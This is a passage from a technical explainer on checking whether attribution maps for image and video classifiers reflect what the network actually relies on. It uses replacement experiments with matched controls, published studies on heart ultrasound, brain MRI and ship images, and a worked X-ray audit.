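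A good control resembles the region in everything except the content the model is suspected of using. Plain sky is a poor control for a logo on a busy background, because replacing sky with other sky changes hardly anything. Another option is to swap the logo for another copy of the same logo, which edits the same place but keeps the content.

One can subtract the signed changes, as here, or their absolute values. If the mark raises the logit by 2 in half the images and lowers it by 2 in the rest, the average signed change is 0 and the average absolute change is 2. Signed changes are suited to testing whether the mark supports "dog", and absolute values to testing whether it affects the logit at all. Absolute values also count random disturbances as effects, so the control is more important when using them.

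Each replacement adds content of its own, which makes the measured effect noisy, so it is necessary to use several fresh replacements and average the results. But more replacements for one photograph can't make up for having few photographs, since the effect may differ from one photograph to another.

When several regions may carry the same evidence, the auditor should also change them together. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that a region can be redundant with another, or decisive only in combination. In the earlier OR network, for example, removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged. If a photograph contains a logo and a photographer's signature, the auditor would run it intact, with each mark replaced separately, and with both replaced. If the logit falls by only 0.1 and 0.2 in the single tests but by 3 in the joint test,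 the network relies on the pair. The control for the joint edit should also replace two areas.

### Deletion curves and retraining

Many published checks of attribution maps also alter the image, but they let the map decide what to alter. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out an early version for colour photographs. They ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels by their scores and replaced the highest-ranking square with random colours, then the next, up to 100 squares or 15.7% of the image. They summarised the resulting deletion curve as

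AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, the sum runs from k = 0 to L, and the result is an average over all images. If the class score falls from 8 to 5 and then to 4, the AOPC after two steps is (0 + 3 + 4)/3, or 2.3. A different order that takes the score from 8 to 7 and then to 4 gets only 1.7.

LRP had a higher area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) than plain gradients and Deconvolution on 5,040 images from each of three collections. The five researchers who ran the test had all helped develop LRP, though the test does not use conservation or any other property specific to LRP.

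The curve, like a rank correlation, depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't validate the percentage that a map gives to a region.

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), for example, compared their own attribution method for video classifiers with MambaLRP in *READ*. MambaLRP is a version of LRP for networks that process a video as one long sequence. They scored each method by the area under its insertion curve, made by restoring the highest-ranking parts first, minus the area under its deletion curve. On a standard set of action videos, MambaLRP scored 0.54 and their own method 0.43 when they ranked patches within each frame. MambaLRP also scored higher when they ranked patches across all frames together.

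Despite its good ranking scores, MambaLRP gave the first frame the most relevance in 67% of 300 clips, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Even on clips of pure noise, relevance tended to fall from the first frame to the last, with a correlation of −0.51 between relevance and frame number. Trędowicz and colleagues had a reason to look for faults in a rival method, but a bias that persists on noise can't come from the content of a video. A watermark's share of the total relevance would therefore depend partly on which frame it appeared in.

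Some tests use the sizes of the scores as well as their order, but one of them, Faithfulness Correlation, couldn't distinguish good maps from bad ones on vision transformers.

Deletion also produces images unlike those the network was trained on. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove-and-retrain. It removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. A fall shows that the removed pixels held information the remaining ones could not replace, but it is weak evidence of what the original network relied on. If the original network used a watermark and ignored the dogs' faces, a new network trained without the watermark could learn to use the faces and lose no accuracy.

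Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, object that deletion, insertion and retraining tests all use the attribution itself to rank parts of the input, which assumes that the ranking is meaningful. If a person outlines the region in advance, the experiment does not use the map, so its result can serve as an independent check on the map.

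### Better tumour maps without a clear gain in faithfulness

Some researchers try to improve maps through explanation regularisation, which adds a training term that rewards the network for maps with a desired property. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested it on 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three tumour types. They trained ResNet-50 networks with and without a term that encourages the Grad-CAM map of a cropped or flipped image to match the original image's map, cropped or flipped in the same way. The training did not use the radiologists' tumour outlines.

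| Measure | Ordinary training | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game: highest pixel on the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map on the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole segments (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps matched the tumour outlines more closely, but of the three tests that altered the images, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The differences in insertion and deletion were no larger than the usual variation between groups of patients (standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07). The results also conflicted within meningiomas, where deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 but insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90.

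Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation is not evidence of greater faithfulness, and their results support this. They never replaced the tumour region as a whole, so the study doesn't show whether regularisation made the network rely more on the tumour. The two kinds of training also produce different networks, so a deletion score can change because the network responds differently to damaged images, even if the map is no better or worse.

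Replacing the tumour with healthy tissue would be especially useful for this data set. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted the tumour type from information outside the tumour, such as the choice of slice. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right about 94 to 95% of the time, yet only 3% and 5% of their maps fell on the tumour. Replacing the tumour, and an equal area elsewhere as a control, could help determine whether the networks relied on other evidence or the maps failed to show the tumour's part in the decision.

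### Replacing the ventricle in heart scans

Han and Kim ran such a test on models that use ultrasound videos to estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The models were R(2+1)D, a CNN for video, and VideoMAE, a transformer. Han and Kim computed Grad-CAM maps for the CNN and used Chefer relevance, which combines attention with gradients, for the transformer.

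The researchers first measured the usual evidence, the fraction of the map's highlighted area that lies inside an expert's tracing of the ventricle. Random maps scored the same way gave a chance level of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children.

For the reliance test, they divided each frame into 7 by 7 cells and filled the ventricle's cells with pixels drawn from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. They avoided black because a black hole in an ultrasound scan is itself a signal. They did this in all 32 frames, and applied the same edit to an equal number of cells elsewhere as a control. The measure is

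u = |EF(ventricle replaced) − EF(original)| − |EF(control replaced) − EF(original)|

where EF is the estimated ejection fraction. If the estimate moves from 55% to 47% without the ventricle and from 55% to 54% without the control region, u is 8 − 1 = 7 points.

The model might instead use something outside the traced ventricle, and the map might be correctly highlighting it. To test this, Han and Kim also replaced the highlighted cells outside the ventricle, using the same control.

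| | VideoMAE, adults | R(2+1)D, adults | R(2+1)D, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle, relative to chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of the ventricle, relative to the control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Videos in which neither region moved the estimate | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those videos, relative to chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| AUC of overlap for predicting dependence | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

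The AUC is the same measure as the AUROC in the watermark experiment. For VideoMAE it was 0.52, so overlap was hardly better than chance at identifying the videos in which the model depended on the ventricle. The CNN's AUC was higher but still modest. In the videos where neither edit changed VideoMAE's estimate, its maps still overlapped the ventricle almost as much as usual.

The maps rarely highlighted good evidence outside the tracing. VideoMAE depended on the highlighted cells but not on the ventricle in only 3.3% of its videos, and the CNN did so in only 4.8% of the adult videos.

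Han and Kim emphasise that the two adult models differ by 18% in overlap but by a factor of three under replacement. This comparison is weaker than the AUC result because the models had different attribution methods, so the overlap figures compare the methods as well as the models. The adult chance level is 0.164, which limits overlap to about 6 times chance, so there is no reason for it to grow in proportion to reliance. The overlap figures also need checking. The raw overlaps of three VideoMAE networks with different random seeds average 0.50, which is 3.0 times the adult chance level, not the reported 3.55, unless the chance level for this model was lower.

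Overlap was higher for children than for adults, but the ventricle's effect relative to the control was lower, so overlap ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

To check for noise, Han and Kim repeated the edits in two independent batches of three replacements per video. The reliability of the combined measurement was 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that the random choice of pixels made no difference, so random variation in the replacements is unlikely to explain the low AUCs. But an error common to all the replacements wouldn't lower the reliability. The blood in the ventricle looks dark on ultrasound, and the replacement pixels come from outside it, so the edit probably brightens the ventricle more than a control region. Part of the measured effect could be a response to the added brightness.

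(They also recommend reporting the AUC because it varied less across VideoMAE's three seeds than overlap did. That is a poor argument here, since an AUC at chance will stay near 0.5 whatever the seed.)

The conclusion reversed when Han and Kim edited more frames. When they edited the only two frames of each video in which the expert had traced the ventricle, VideoMAE's estimate moved by 0.0173 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.0182 for the control, and in 95% of the videos neither edit mattered. That result alone would suggest that the model doesn't use the ventricle. But the other 30 frames still showed it, and editing all 32 doubled the effect relative to the control. This is the same redundancy as with the logo and the signature, but over time instead of space.

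### Planted hull colours

Ventricle scans have no known right answer, so it helps to repeat the comparison with a cue that researchers planted. In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) trained networks to tell two groups of ships apart by the superstructure, the part above the deck. They tinted the hulls red or blue so that the colour matched the label in 90% of the training images, and used five training methods that suppress such shortcuts to different degrees. They measured reliance by the flip rate, the fraction of correctly classified ships whose prediction changes when the hull changes colour. They also measured how much of each map fell on the hull, which covers about 12% of the image.

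| Training method | Accuracy on the worst group | Flip rate | Grad-CAM share | Integrated Gradients share | RISE share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Extra weight on earlier errors | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
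| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Here a group is one combination of label and hull colour. RISE scores parts of an image by running the network with random parts hidden.

The flip rate varies by 0.27 across the networks, while the attribution share never varies by more than 0.05. With Integrated Gradients, the network with the lowest flip rate has a slightly higher share on the hull than one that flips almost three times as often. An auditor couldn't have told from the maps alone which networks had largely stopped using the colour.

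Mohammad and Younis conclude that attribution shows where a model looks, not how much the decision depends on that part. The two ranges have different units, so their ratio of about five to one means little, but the lack of a clear relationship is a problem for anyone who reads shares as reliance. The maps can be partly defended because a hull has a shape as well as a colour, and a network could stop using the colour while still using the shape. The regional share includes both, whereas recolouring tests only the colour. An auditor who suspects a particular cue within a region should therefore change only that cue.

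The flip rates in the table have no control subtracted. Recolouring could change predictions just by making the picture look unusual, but flip rates were only 0.02 to 0.08 for a small planted watermark, which the networks did not learn.

Mohammad and Younis did use a control when they swapped whole parts between ships. They divided each ship into six parts, three of the hull and three of the superstructure, and replaced parts with those of another ship. If the other ship is of a different type, the swap changes both the evidence about the type and the look of the picture. A swap with a ship of the same type leaves similar seams but keeps the type, so they subtracted its effect:

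corrected influence = flip rate with a different type − flip rate with the same type

In a network that recognises 26 types of ship, replacing one part of a ship with a part from a different type changed the prediction in 18% of comparisons. Replacing it with a part from the same type, as a control, changed the prediction in 12%. Only the difference of 6 percentage points measures sensitivity to the part's type-specific appearance.

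The subtraction assumes that the traces left by both kinds of swap affect the model equally. A tanker's hull may fit another tanker better than it fits a ferry, which would make the corrected figure too high. When Mohammad and Younis chose the other ships at random instead of by similar proportions, the parts fitted less well. The hull's corrected share of the total only changed from 0.51 to 0.52, however, which partly addresses this concern.

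The ship network also shows that sensitivity to a region doesn't mean the region decides the class. The hull accounted for 46% of the corrected sensitivity. But when a hull of one type was paired with a superstructure of another, the network predicted the superstructure's type 73% of the time, the hull's type only 4.8%, and a third type in the remaining cases. The mismatched hull often disrupted the prediction without changing it to the hull's type.

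Maps do sometimes change when someone corrects a network. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) reports that a corrected network assigned far less relevance to the outline of a laptop's lid, which had been a spurious cue. This is evidence that a large correction can be visible in the maps, but it comes from selected examples. In the ship networks, a large fall in reliance left the maps nearly unchanged.

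### Do these results apply to LRP and SHAP?

None of these three studies tested a standard LRP rule or Shapley values. The heart study used Grad-CAM and Chefer relevance, the ship study used Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and RISE, and the tumour study used only Grad-CAM. The ship result is the most relevant to SHAP, because GradientSHAP averages gradients as Integrated Gradients does.

Exact Shapley values for whole regions may be better evidence of reliance, because calculating them includes replacing each region in the full image, though without a control. But they average this effect with the region's effect when other regions are missing, so they can misstate how much the model relies on the region.

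Some studies have compared LRP or SHAP with interventions, but they changed something other than a region or had no matched control. Asare and colleagues compared SHAP shares with the effect of blacking out an endoscope inset, but did not edit a control region. Work on language models has compared LRP with removing one word or token at a time, and the results depended on the LRP rule. *RelP* (2025) applies LRP to components inside language models and defines a component's causal contribution as the effect of replacing its activation with its activation on another text.

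The closest test of SHAP was also done inside a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored features that a separate network had extracted from GPT-2 small's activations, and compared the scores with the effects of switching the features off. In part of the experiment, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but matched the measured effects poorly, so agreement between the methods was not evidence that any of them had found the features that mattered.

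The same work tested whether attribution could identify a change in a text's sentiment. Attribution did fairly well when the change inserted sentiment (AUROC 0.79) but hardly better than chance when the change deleted it (0.52 and 0.51), although the model's output correctly reflected the deletion in 77% of pairs. This fits the earlier problem of a network that treats a missing watermark as evidence. It is uncertain how far the results carry over to regions of an image.

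A method can also look worse than it is when its baseline differs from the replacement used in the test. *FlyHack* (2026) scored connections in a model of a visual system, then replaced each connection's signal with an average value and measured the effect. One gradient-based method's ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects when the method used that average as its baseline, but only 0.13 when the baseline was zero. Before concluding that SHAP fails a replacement test, an auditor should compute it using the test's replacement content as the baseline.

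### When the test itself misleads

The network may have no sensible way to classify the edited image. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) explains how this can make an irrelevant feature look important. Training data determine a classifier's boundary only where there are examples, and elsewhere its position is somewhat arbitrary. Setting a feature to zero can push images into an area without examples, and the resulting errors look like reliance on the feature. Comparing several replacements helps reveal this. For example, a black square might lower the logit by 3, while background from other photographs lowers it by 0.4, as does generated background like the lung tissue in the Sybil audit. If so, most of the drop of 3 is probably a response to the black square.

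A null result can mean that the same information is available elsewhere in the image. Han and Kim point out that a model could get equivalent information from the heart muscle around the ventricle. Their result would still be right about reliance, because the estimate didn't need the ventricle's own pixels, but it wouldn't show that the ventricle played no part in the computation.

Some models can also compensate for missing content. VideoMAE was first trained to reconstruct hidden parts of videos, so it may infer enough about an edited ventricle from its surroundings. This could explain some of the 62% of videos in which neither edit mattered, though Han and Kim didn't test it. Replacing the content with something contradictory is a harder test than hiding it. For the heart, this might mean inserting the ventricle of a patient with a much lower ejection fraction. It also helps to run the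 test on a network with a planted shortcut, as Mohammad and Younis did. If the edit has no effect even there, a null result on the audited network is very weak evidence that it doesn't use the region.

An average can hide large effects in a few cases. A mean fall of 0.5 in the logit could come from a fall of 0.5 in every image, or from a fall of 5 in a tenth of them and none in the rest. In the second case, the network might make serious errors on a small group of patients even though the average change looked small. On average, VideoMAE's estimate moved twice as much when the ventricle was changed as when the control region was, even though neither region mattered in most videos.

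### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A network scores chest X-rays for pneumonia. In its training data, hospital A's marker appears in a corner of 80% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without. On average, composite LRP maps attribute a net 30% of the pneumonia score to the marker. An auditor wants to know whether the network relies on the marker.

Before running anything, the auditor chooses the pneumonia logit as the output and outlines the marker with a margin of three pixels. The sample is 200 new X-rays with the marker, regardless of what the network predicts for them. Each image gets ten different replacements, which are corners of other X-rays that have no marker. The auditor also makes the same edit in the opposite corner and swaps the marker for another copy of itself.

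| Edit | Average fall in the pneumonia logit |
|---|---|
| Marker replaced with background | 1.10 |
| Opposite corner replaced with background | 0.15 |
| Marker replaced with another copy of the marker | 0.10 |

The fall is 0.95 larger for the marker than for the opposite corner. This difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 across the 200 images, so the standard error of the mean is 1.4/√200, or about 0.10, and the 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 1.14. Swapping in another copy of the marker has little effect, which suggests that seams around it aren't the cause. Using generated background as the replacement gives a similar difference of 0.90. Using a black square gives 1.9, but the auditor discards that figure because blacking out the opposite corner also has a large effect.

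The images fall into two groups. In 70 of them, mostly with faint signs of disease, the difference averages 2.6. In the other 130 it averages 0.06, so the marker appears not to matter. The auditor therefore tests those 130 again, this time also replacing the cloudy area of the lung with generated healthy tissue:

| Edit in the 130 X-rays | Average fall, less the matching control |
|---|---|
| Marker only | 0.06 |
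| Cloudy area only | 1.2 |
| Both | 3.0 |

After the cloudy area is removed, removing the marker lowers the logit by a further 1.8. The model uses the marker as a backup cue in these images, and the marker would matter if the disease were harder to see.

The auditor then pastes the marker onto 200 X-rays from other hospitals. This raises the pneumonia logit by 0.8 more than pasting a plain letter of the same size and brightness in the same place. So the network responds to this marker in particular, and the marker raises the score even for patients in whom it is unrelated to disease.

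Finally, the auditor checks whether the LRP share could have identified the 70 X-rays in which the marker mattered most. The share's AUC is 0.58, only slightly better than guessing, so the auditor doesn't report the 30% as a measure of reliance. The auditor reports that in 200 X-rays with hospital A's marker, replacing the marker with background lowered this network's pneumonia logit by an average of 0.95 more than the same edit in the opposite corner (95% interval 0.76 to 1.14), and that 70 of the X-rays accounted for nearly all of the difference.
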